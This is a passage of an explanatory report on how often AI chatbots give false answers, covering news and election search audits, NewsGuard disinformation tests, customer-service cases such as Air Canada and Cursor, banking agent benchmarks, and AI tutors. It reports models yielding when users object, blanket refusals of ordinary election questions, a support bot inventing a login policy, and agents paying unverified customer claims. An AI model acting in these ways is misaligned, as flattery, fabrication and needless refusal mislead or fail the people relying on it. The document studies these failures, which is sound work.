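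The climate test shows how models respond when users object, but researchers played the users, so it does not show that real users want a model to give in. Someone who disputes an answer may be testing it, or may want to hear why they are wrong. The evidence that people reward agreement comes from the ratings and votes. Those ratings could plausibly lead models to give in, because preference training turns them into rewards, but the UNESCO researchers did not test this by comparing models with different training.

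The effect of a user's doubts depends on the setting. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that when users signaled skepticism about a scientific consensus, models did not shift toward false balance, which presents a settled question as an open debate. The response also differed between models. Revealing a skeptical view in a question puts milder pressure on a model than rejecting an answer it has already given. A model may therefore answer a climate skeptic's first question accurately but change its answer if the skeptic argues.

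## Audits of AI search and of chatbots used for search

A chatbot that can search the web need not rely on what it learned in training, but its answers then depend on the pages it finds. Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026) reports that 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's latest international survey use chatbots for news, up from 7% in 2025. Google also places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the results of many searches, so people see them without choosing to use a chatbot.

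Broadcasters, fact-checkers and academics audit AI search tools and chatbots by asking them questions and grading the answers. An audit covers the whole product, including its search engine and the pages that publishers allow it to read, so it tests more than a benchmark of the facts stored in a model does.

### How a search answer goes wrong

A chatbot may answer a question without searching the web, in which case its answer may be out of date. For example, it might give an Arizona voter an old deadline for fixing a problem with the signature on their mail ballot. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) graded answers to questions about US elections. Only a third of the answers that cited no sources were accurate and complete.

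If the model does search, it writes one or more queries. It can misinterpret the question or repeat a mistake from it in a query. For example, if a user misremembers who said something, the model may search for the wrong person.

The system then chooses which of the resulting pages to read, and these may be unreliable, outdated or about something slightly different. Arizona law used to give voters five business days after a federal election to fix a signature, but a temporary law changed this to five calendar days for elections through 2026. De la Fuente and colleagues tested six models, and all but Gemini gave the old deadline in at least one answer. A voter who relied on the old deadline in November 2026 could have been two days late.

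Next, the model writes an answer based on the pages, and it can misread them. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical radio segment as news and misquoted the segment, according to the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

Finally, the system adds citations. Gemini's link for the joke led to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph that contained none of the information in the answer. A bad citation prevents the reader from checking the answer, even if the answer is true. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

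Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured which of these steps causes the most errors. For two weeks in February 2026, they turned each day's BBC stories in six languages into five-option multiple-choice questions. They put 2,100 questions to six chatbots with web search turned on. Gemini 3 Flash did best, answering 95.6% correctly, while GPT-5 got 85.0% and the older, smaller GPT-4o mini got 69.0%.

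Three language models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that in 38.8% of them the chatbot had not found a sufficiently relevant page. In another 32.7%, it had answered from a page on the same subject that gave different facts. For example, a BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but one chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. When a chatbot found the right page, it almost always picked the right answer.

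Multiple-choice questions probably undercount the errors models make when writing answers, because the model only has to recognize the right option. The options also give clues. With search turned off, the models Suzgun and colleagues tested still got 51–61% right, although the questions were about news more recent than the models' training text and random guessing would get 20%. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16–17 percentage points on average.

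Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other five languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but when answering Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent all queries from servers in the United States, which may have made English pages more likely to appear.

A chatbot's access to pages also depends on agreements and legal restrictions. The BBC tries to stop AI companies from copying its site without permission. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, while Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of its answers. Claude still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, so it could usually find the same facts elsewhere.

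Mistakes in the question reduced accuracy far more. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in some of the questions about US and Canadian news so that each assumed something false. Four leading chatbots answered 88–96% of these questions correctly in their original form, but only 19–70% after the change. Noticing the false detail did not guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged 59% and answered 70% correctly, because its search often found the right facts anyway.

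### News answers and their sources

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the best-known audit of chatbots' answers about news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audiences, and each broadcaster told the assistants to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. Journalists graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sources and context, and on whether they separated opinion from fact or added a slant.

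According to the EBU and BBC, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers. An answer could fail on sourcing because its link didn't support the claim or because it had no link. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and significant problems with missing context affected 14%. News reports often quote the 45% figure as the share of answers that were false, but it covers all of these problems.

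Gemini also raised the average considerably. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sources, compared with 30–37% for the other three assistants.

Leaving sourcing aside, the assistants had the most trouble with stories that were changing quickly or open to interpretation. Journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll from an earthquake in Myanmar and 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

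The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's results with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The assistants declined 3% of questions in the first round and 0.5% in the second, though the second figure covers all the broadcasters. So assistants can answer more questions and still make fewer serious errors.

The broadcasters have a stake in the results, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Suzgun and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that chatbots now get most details of the news right, but each question had one checkable answer, so the results don't show whether a chatbot can fairly explain a dispute.

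In 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested citations by giving AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asking them to identify each article and its publisher. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Search was the only tool to answer all 200 queries. It got 28% completely right and 57% completely wrong. Perplexity had the lowest failure rate, at 37%.

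The Next Web adds that the numbers have not improved since. But it bases this on other audits, which tested chatbots with questions about the news instead of excerpts to trace, so they can't show whether citations have become more reliable.

### Rules that change or vary by place

Election rules are a hard test for AI search because they differ between states and change between elections, and outdated pages stay online. In an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization, De la Fuente and colleagues tested the free models of six chatbots in June 2026. They chose ten US states, partly because the rules there had recently changed or were in dispute. For each state, they wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as whether people can vote by mail, and five leading questions based on false or disputed claims. They asked every question once in English and once in Spanish,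 which produced 2,400 answers.

For the ordinary questions, the researchers compiled complete answers from official sources. A language model compared each chatbot answer with these, and seven analysts then graded the chatbot answers by hand. Of the English answers, 71% were accurate and complete. Another 16% were correct but unclear or lacked something a voter might need, such as a deadline, and 12% were wrong or outdated.

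GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. The other four scored between 61% and 66%. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of Election Day as November 4 instead of November 3.

Many of the errors came from outdated rules. In 2025 a court ruled that Pennsylvania could not reject a mail ballot solely because the voter had left the date off the envelope or written the wrong one. Every model still warned in at least one language that such a mistake could invalidate a ballot. Several answers about Minnesota said that the witness for an absentee ballot must be a registered voter in the state or a notary, although any adult US citizen has qualified since 2024.

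Models also left out facts they could supply when asked directly. Utah asks voters to write four digits of an identification number on their mail ballots, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained that a ballot could count without them.

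In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%, and 18% were wrong or outdated. Most of the gap with English came from omissions, although the Spanish answers were at least as long. The models may also have searched less often in Spanish. One in six Spanish answers to the leading questions had no linked source, compared with about 3% in English.

Impressive-looking sources were not a reliable sign of accuracy. GPT-5.5 cited the fewest sources of the six models, and 95% of its citations for the ordinary questions were to government sites. Gemini cited three times as many sources, 38% of them government sites, and did nearly as well. In a separate study by the company Forum AI, answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden factual errors, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*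 (2026).

Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. That is three times the share of English answers that ISD's analysts judged wrong or outdated, but the studies used different questions and grading rules.

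A chatbot could reduce the harm from such errors by referring voters to the officials who run the election. The States United Democracy Center (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search and found that fewer than half of nearly 1,000 answers directed voters to their state's official election website.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has found similar problems with rules in the United Kingdom. Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, reports that the chatbots answered many questions accurately and that none repeated the central falsehoods behind sensitive topics. But they sometimes gave outdated figures or policies as current, and several described rules that apply in one of the four UK nations as though they applied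 in all of them.

Asking the same questions every day also reveals intermittent errors. ISD's researchers asked each question only once per language, so they could not tell whether a chatbot that gave the wrong deadline would have given the right one an hour later.

### Thin coverage and planted pages

A search engine returns pages that match a query, whether or not they are true. A false report about a widely covered event has to compete with many reliable ones, but reliable outlets have usually written nothing about an invented event, so the invented reports may be the only pages that match. Researchers call a topic with little reliable coverage a data void. Propagandists can fill one by publishing the same story on dozens of websites, so that a search finds what appear to be several sources in agreement.

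NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false stories from a network of fake local newspapers run from Moscow. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* gives the results for 570 prompts. The chatbots repeated the false story in 152 answers and repeated it with a disclaimer in another 29, together 32% of the total. They debunked it in 245 and declined to answer in 144.

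Thin coverage can cause errors even when nobody has planted false information. In Arizona, all six models in ISD's audit did fairly poorly. De la Fuente and colleagues think this is because current information about the state's rules was hard to find. In Ohio and North Carolina, the best models did well and the worst did very badly, so the information was available to models that could find and use it.

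Plentiful coverage helps chatbots refute false claims. The six chatbots ISD tested refuted 91% of the false or misleading claims in its leading questions in English and 89% in Spanish. They did best on well-known allegations of fraud that journalists had already checked, and worse on vaguer claims. Five of the six failed in at least one language to refute a claim about illegal ballot collection in North Carolina. ISD found no sign that anyone had successfully planted material in the election answers.

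However, a published correction doesn't always stop chatbots from repeating a false claim. Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave its staff misinformation about fake images and false claims, in some cases after it had published articles debunking them. Restricting a model to selected evidence may work better. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes giving models a database of such evidence as the most promising current approach to automated fact-checking. The database helps only with claims someone has already investigated.

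### What happened when chatbots stopped declining

In 2024, chatbots often declined to discuss the news. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* reports that Google's Gemini often refused questions about that year's British general election. NewsGuard's regular audits cover the period when this changed. Each audit tests ten or eleven chatbots on ten false claims circulating in the news at the time. For each claim, the researchers ask a neutral question, ask a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and try to get the chatbot to produce misinformation.

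NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. The table also includes June and July 2025. In the net score, debunking a false claim counts as a right answer and repeating it counts as a wrong one.

| Audit | Repeated the claim | Declined | Debunked the claim | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 33 |
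| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32 |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 55 |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 30 |

Over the year, the chatbots went from declining almost a third of the prompts to answering all of them. For every 100 prompts, they gave 17 more false answers and 14 more correct ones. The net score (correct answers minus false ones) barely changed, but with any larger penalty for false answers, the chatbots did clearly worse in 2025. Their answers also became less reliable, repeating the false claim 26% of the time in 2024 (18 out of 69 answers) and 35% of the time in 2025.

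The audits show a fall in refusals much more clearly than any trend in false information. The reported near-doubling of false information depends heavily on which months are compared. From July to August 2025, the rate rose by 15 points, almost as much as over the whole year. The false claims tested differ from one audit to the next, and NewsGuard attributed a high rate in June to a month of major breaking news, including the war between Israel and Iran. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% in January 2026.

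Figures for individual chatbots are even less certain, because each answers only about 30 prompts per audit. Euronews (2025) reports that 10% of Claude's answers contained a falsehood in August 2025, which would be three answers. Perplexity's rate changed the most, rising from 0% to 46%.

NewsGuard attributes the increase to web search, which lets chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposes them to unreliable pages. This is plausible, but the audits can't separate the effect of search from the effect of the companies' decision to let chatbots answer more questions. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that in 2024 developers had trained most chatbots to decline most questions about news and politics.

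These refusals often followed rules about a topic, regardless of how likely the model was to be right. A chatbot that declines every election question withholds the election date as well as doubtful claims. Dropping such a rule is different from rewarding a model for guessing. The audits are consistent with Xing's argument that refusing too often is bad for business, but they contain no data on what users would have done if the refusals had continued.

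### AI Overviews, ordinary links and the law

People who don't use AI search usually read ordinary search results, which can also be false. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the American broadcaster NPR, compares the two. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them. They put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had in fact shelled it, and every chatbot rejected the premise, as did Google's AI Overview.

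Overall, the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false stories. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted how often each failed to challenge the false story at all. A page of links failed only if every relevant result repeated the story. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than links, and AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often than links. The test favors links, because a page passes if one relevant result doesn't repeat the story, even if the user never opens that result. The chatbots' advantage is therefore convincing for stories of this kind.

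Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of those they covered. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers counted as failures still gave useful context and links.

NPR also describes a study from Washington University in St. Louis, in which about one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacked support in the cited sources. A small fraction of these unsupported claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. The figure differs from an error rate because it would include true statements with no citation and leave out false claims repeated accurately from a cited page.

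A search engine can decline to answer more easily than a chatbot because it can leave out the summary and still show the links. Bing displayed a summary for fewer than half of NPR's questions. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for them.

Courts may give companies another reason to withhold doubtful summaries. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable in May 2026 for harmful false statements in AI Overviews. Search engines have long had legal protection because they display what other people have published. The court treated the Overview as Google's "own statement", which removed that protection.

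If other courts agree, a false summary about a person or company could cost Google money. This would act like the penalty for wrong answers in an open rubric. Without it, a search company might count only the benefit of answering. But the ruling does not bind courts in other countries, and a wrong election deadline may not give anyone grounds to sue.

### What counts as a failure

Some of the highest error rates in the news come from strict grading. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports a 57% failure rate in a test by Saturn, a British company that provides AI to financial advisers. Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions, five times each, about subjects such as pensions, mortgages and inheritance tax. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline.

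More than half of the failures were omissions. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, or about 3.5% of all answers, and outdated guidance made up 2.3% of failures. An omission can still be costly, for example if it leads someone to miss a tax deadline. But "wrong most of the time" suggests that most answers contained false statements, which these figures don't show. Saturn sells to advisers who compete with free chatbots, so it has an interest in the result.

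The table shows how much the rates depend on what the graders counted.

| Audit | Reported failures | What counted as a failure | Narrower count |
|---|---|---|---|
| News answers (EBU and BBC) | 45% | Any significant problem, including poor sourcing or missing context | 20% had significant problems with accuracy |
| Election answers in English (de la Fuente and colleagues) | 29% | Wrong, outdated, unclear or incomplete | 12% were wrong or outdated |
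| Election answers in Spanish (de la Fuente and colleagues) | 45% | The same | 18% were wrong or outdated |
| Financial answers (Randall) | 57% | Any required item missing or wrong | About 5% had invented or outdated rules |

The last figure is a minimum for false financial answers, because Randall does not list the categories for about a third of the failures, some of which may have been wrong calculations.

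The choice of questions affects an audit's results as much as the grading does. NewsGuard uses only false claims that are already spreading, and ISD chose states where the rules had recently changed. Auditors have good reasons to concentrate on such cases, because errors there are likely and do the most harm. But their results don't show how often a chatbot is wrong about ordinary questions, such as those about recipes, train lines or the heights of mountains.

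Audit results also go out of date quickly. By the time the EBU and BBC published theirs in October 2025, OpenAI had replaced the model behind ChatGPT. ISD tested GPT-5.5 in June 2026 and published in September, when OpenAI's flagship was GPT-6 Astra. Most audits test free versions because most people use them, and these can be much weaker than paid ones. In Saturn's test, free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%.

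Some features of audits make the products look better than they do in ordinary use. Most search engines can find BBC articles more easily than a small local newspaper's. ISD's researchers asked single, clearly worded questions, whereas real users get details wrong and argue with the answer. The researchers reached five of the six models through the developers' programming interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards built into the public apps. Voters may therefore have received better or worse answers than the researchers did.

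## Evidence from customer service

A customer-service chatbot answers questions about one company's rules, such as how long a buyer has to return a coat or what a bank charges for a replacement card. The correct answer is whatever the company has decided. *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out that such internal knowledge was usually not in a model's training data, so the bot has to retrieve it from the company's own documents.

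A company buys its customer service chatbot and writes the instructions, but its customers have to rely on the answers. Any chatbot that makes up an airline's refund rule misinforms the passenger, but if the chatbot is the airline's own, the airline may also have to pay the refund.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people traveling because of a death in the family. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the reply from a screenshot. According to the reply, passengers who "have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline said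 it did not accept requests after travel.

Moffatt booked flights there and back for about C$1,640. An employee had said on the phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt applied for the refund on November 17 and exchanged emails with the airline into February 2023. That month, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link. The airline still refused to pay, so Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

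Air Canada argued that it could not be held liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule on another page, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. In February 2024 he ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees.

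The ruling has limited legal weight. The tribunal hears claims of up to C$5,000, according to the law firm Lerners, and is not a court, according to Business Law Today. Air Canada mentioned contract terms in its defense but never produced them, so the case does not settle whether a well-drafted disclaimer would protect a company.

The Air Canada case is also weak evidence about hallucination. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) calls the refund policy "fabricated", but Air Canada never disclosed how its chatbot worked. Moffatt used the chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and an employee may have written the reply in advance.

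Lawyers still use Moffatt's case as their reference point. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) begin with it in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, which examines whether a South African company would be liable for its chatbot. The best-known ruling of 2026, the Munich court's decision on Google's AI Overviews, concerned search. According to Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves. The court rejected this argument, which resembles Air Canada's failed argument about its other web page.

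### Cursor's login policy

The Cursor case did involve an AI bot that made up a rule. Cursor is an AI coding assistant from the company Anysphere. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that in April 2025, customers found that Cursor logged them out when they switched between devices. One wrote to customer support and got an email from the bot, "Sam", saying the logouts were intentional. eWeek quotes the email's claim that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

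Sam was a bot, and Cursor had no such policy. The exchange spread on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and some customers said they were canceling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a cofounder, replied on Reddit that customers were free to use several machines and that an AI support bot had given an incorrect response. Anysphere had recently changed how it secured login sessions and was investigating whether this had caused the logouts.

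Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reports that Truell later said the company had refunded the user and begun labeling AI-written support replies. Truell also said it had traced the logouts to a race condition, a bug that appears only when events happen in a certain order, and fixed it.

No policy document could have contained the right answer, because the company had not yet found the bug. The bot could have avoided the error only by saying that it could not explain the logouts and passing the question to a person. That might also have alerted the engineers to the bug sooner.

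### How common such errors are

Case reports cannot show how often service bots give false answers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* includes a New York Times report that several Cursor customers received the false policy, but it does not give the number of other emails the bot answered or how many of those answers were right. If someone wrote Air Canada's reply in advance, every passenger who asked about bereavement fares may have received it.

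An error usually becomes public only if a customer notices it, keeps the evidence and complains. Moffatt had a screenshot and spent 15 months pursuing a claim for C$880, which few people would do. But journalists also have no reason to report a bot's correct answers. The known cases could therefore be a few errors among millions of good answers or a small sample of a common problem.

Companies' own figures may not measure how accurately AI answers customers. Truell said in December 2025 that AI handled 80% of support tickets from Cursor's employees (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). That figure doesn't cover customers' tickets, and a ticket can count as handled even if the bot's answer was wrong.

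Evidence from companies that brought human staff back can be just as weak. Goldman quotes Amiram Shachar, who runs the security company Upwind, as saying that in February 2025 the payments company Klarna gave up on replacing all its human agents after complaints about hallucinations. Shachar does not work for Klarna and did not say how many complaints there were. A company may also have other reasons to rehire people.

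### Tests with simulated customers

Controlled tests can measure a failure rate because the researchers know how many conversations took place. The best known are the τ-bench (tau-bench) tests from Sierra, a company that sells AI service agents. One language model plays a customer, and the model being tested talks to it and uses tools to look up or change records. The tested model passes if the database ends up in the correct state, for example with the right order canceled.

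The early versions largely gave the model the company's rules in advance. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* reports that 24 of the 50 tasks in the original airline test have known faults, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, so some of the early versions' scores are unreliable. Models have almost solved a later test about telephone service, where LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%.

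*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, March 2026), a banking version, is much harder because the model has to find the rules itself. It contains 698 documents for an invented bank and 97 tasks that require an average of 19 documents and 10 actions each. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects increases while a dispute is pending, so the order matters, but many models handled the requests in the order the customer made them.

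GPT-5.2 had the best result, at 25.5%. Finding the documents was only part of the difficulty. Claude 4.5 Opus completed 24.7% of attempts when it had to search for the documents and 39.7% when the researchers gave it exactly the ones it needed.

Newer models score higher. ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026) reports 37.4% for GPT-5.5 in May 2026. Artificial Analysis's *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now ranks Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis runs the test itself, so differences in setup may explain some of the rise, but they probably don't explain a doubling of the score.

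Shi and colleagues ran each task four times, which shows how consistent the models were. With one search method, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 24.7% of attempts, or 96 out of 388. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded four times in a row on only

0.247⁴ ≈ 0.4% of tasks

It actually did so on 13 of the 97 tasks (13.4%), which account for 52 of the 96 successes. The other 44 successes came from at least 15 tasks on which it also failed at least once, since each of these can have contributed at most three. A company that tried each task once before launch would have counted some of those tasks as solved, and its customers would have gotten different results for the same request.

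A model can fail this test without making a false statement. Shi and colleagues used language models to sort the failures and found that about 23% involved inefficient searching or unjustified assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many models treated this as a question about credit cards. In about 4% of failures, the model accepted a customer's claim without checking it. In one such task, a customer said the bank had approved a dispute and asked for the money, and many models paid it even though the bank's system showed that the dispute was still under review.

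The test provides little evidence about errors like Cursor's. Only two of the 97 tasks check whether a model avoids making something up when the documents contain no answer. The simulated customers also write more clearly than many real ones.

### Why a bot may guess instead of handing over

A bot that lacks the answer can usually pass the customer to an employee, but that costs the company money. When California considered a law requiring access to human agents, CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, warned of "massive costs". Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) argued that businesses use chatbots largely to handle swings in demand.

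A company that wants these savings may instruct its bot to resolve every query and hand customers over to a human only as a last resort. If fine-tuning has already trained the model to answer rather than say "I don't know", such instructions strengthen that tendency. This is an inference from the incentives, since the instructions for Air Canada's and Cursor's bots are not public.

An invented example shows how guessing can pay. Suppose a handover costs a company $5 in staff time, and a wrong answer costs it $800 if the customer discovers the error and pursues it, but nothing otherwise. If one wrong answer in 100 comes back to the company, each costs $8 on average. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, guessing is cheaper than a handover when

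(1 − *p*) × $8 < $5

which is true whenever *p* is above 37.5%. If one wrong answer in ten comes back, the average cost is $80 and the threshold rises to about 94%. The company therefore has less reason to prevent errors that customers don't notice, even though those customers bear the cost.

Such errors can look like successes. If a Cursor customer had believed the one-device rule and stopped writing to support, a system that counts finished conversations would have recorded the problem as resolved.

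How vendors charge for bots also matters. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). This makes handovers cheaper for Zendesk's clients, but it also means Zendesk earns more when its bot finishes the conversation.

### Remedies

One remedy is to restrict a bot to answering from company policy and have it cite the passage it used. Someone, or a second program, must still check that the passage supports the answer, because Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct rule in the same reply that contradicted it. Choosing the right passages also matters. When Shi and colleagues put the bank's entire document collection in the prompt, the best models succeeded in only about 12% of attempts, less often than when they searched the collection.

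Even a well-supported answer can misapply the rule, since models have failed when given exactly the right documents. For those cases, a company can require the bot to hand the customer over to an employee whenever it is unsure or finds no relevant policy. This carries a version of the utility tax, because the bot will also hand over questions it would have answered correctly. Here, though, the customer can still get the answer from the employee, which takes staff time.

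California's AB 1609, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, regulates customer service at businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, when a customer asks for a human agent, these businesses must make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or schedule an appointment within one business day. They must also disclose when a customer is talking to a chatbot. The maximum fine is $5,000 per violation, according to PYMNTS.

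The office of Assemblymember Zbur (2026), who introduced the bill, was mainly concerned about people stuck in automated systems, which can delay them in getting medication or arranging travel. The law will do less about false answers, because a customer who believes the bot has no reason to ask for a person. It also wouldn't have covered Cursor's support bot "Sam" in April 2025, when Cursor's maker, Anysphere, had annual revenue of about $100 million.

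Reviewing transcripts can catch errors that customers believe. Air Canada noted its chatbot's error only after Moffatt sent the screenshot, almost three months after the conversation, and Cursor's false policy became widely known through Reddit. Employees who regularly checked a sample of replies against the written policy might have found either error earlier. They could also ask the bot the same question several times, since the banking test shows that one correct attempt is weak evidence that the next will be correct. It is unclear how much such reviews reduce errors, because neither company published an error rate from before or after its fix.

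## Evidence from education

Students are badly placed to catch a chatbot's mistakes because they ask about things they don't yet understand. A customer who relies on a false refund rule usually finds out when the company refuses to pay, but a student who learns a wrong method may not find out until the exam.

### How often AI tutors are wrong

LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google had fine-tuned for teaching, had a very low error rate in a trial in five British secondary schools in May and June 2025 (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*). The students, aged 13 to 15, were using Eedi, an online mathematics platform. When some of them got a question wrong, LearnLM drafted each message of a tutoring chat, and a qualified teacher approved, edited or replaced the draft before the student saw it.

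The teachers sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. After the trial, they reviewed the drafts they had changed and found five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. Google's *Our latest commitments in AI and learning* presents the 0.1% as the share of all messages with factual errors. But the review covered only the changed drafts, so the count excludes any error that a teacher missed and sent to a student. The true rate was probably still low, since it would have been about 1.4% even if the teachers had caught only one error in ten.

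LearnLM's task also made factual errors easy to avoid. The platform gave it the question, the correct solution, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. Its instructions were to write short messages, ask one question at a time and never give the answer. A message such as "What's 2x – 10x?" may be good tutoring, but it contains almost nothing that could be false.

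Older counts of errors are far higher. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave high school students in Turkey two mathematics tutors built on GPT-4. One of them, GPT Base, worked like ordinary ChatGPT and received only the text of the problem. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the researchers sent GPT Base the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of 57 practice problems. It answered correctly 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its answers and made only arithmetic errors in 8%.

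In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) used the December 2022 version of ChatGPT to write worked solutions. Its solutions to 32% of the problems failed quality checks. When they generated ten solutions to each problem and kept the most common answer, the failure rate fell to almost zero in algebra and 13% in statistics. *Beyond Final Answers* reports that several later ChatGPT models, up to o1-preview, gave the right final answer to 85.5% of college algebra problems, but only 56.6% of their tutoring conversations were free of errors.

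| Source | Model | Unit counted | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pardos and Bhandari | ChatGPT 3.5 | Worked solution | 32% |
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4 | Answer | 49% |
| *Beyond Final Answers* | Five ChatGPT models | Whole conversation | 43% |
| LearnLM Team and Eedi | LearnLM | Single message | At least 0.1% |

The difference in units explains only part of the gap. If each conversation in *Beyond Final Answers* had ten tutor messages and errors occurred independently, a 56.6% share of error-free conversations would mean that about 5.5% of messages contained an error, which is still about 40 times the LearnLM figure.

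Accuracy also depends on the subject, as the difference between algebra and statistics suggests, and on the age of the model. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models would get far more of the Turkish school's problems right. But the information in the prompt may matter most. Bastani and colleagues' other tutor, GPT Tutor, used the same GPT-4 model, but its instructions included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes. They write that it rarely made mistakes.

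LearnLM's five errors were in its drafts, so supervision does not explain its low figure. The teachers' role was to stop errors from reaching students. They spent little of their effort on this, since 44% of their changes adjusted the pace of the conversation and another 20% adjusted its tone.

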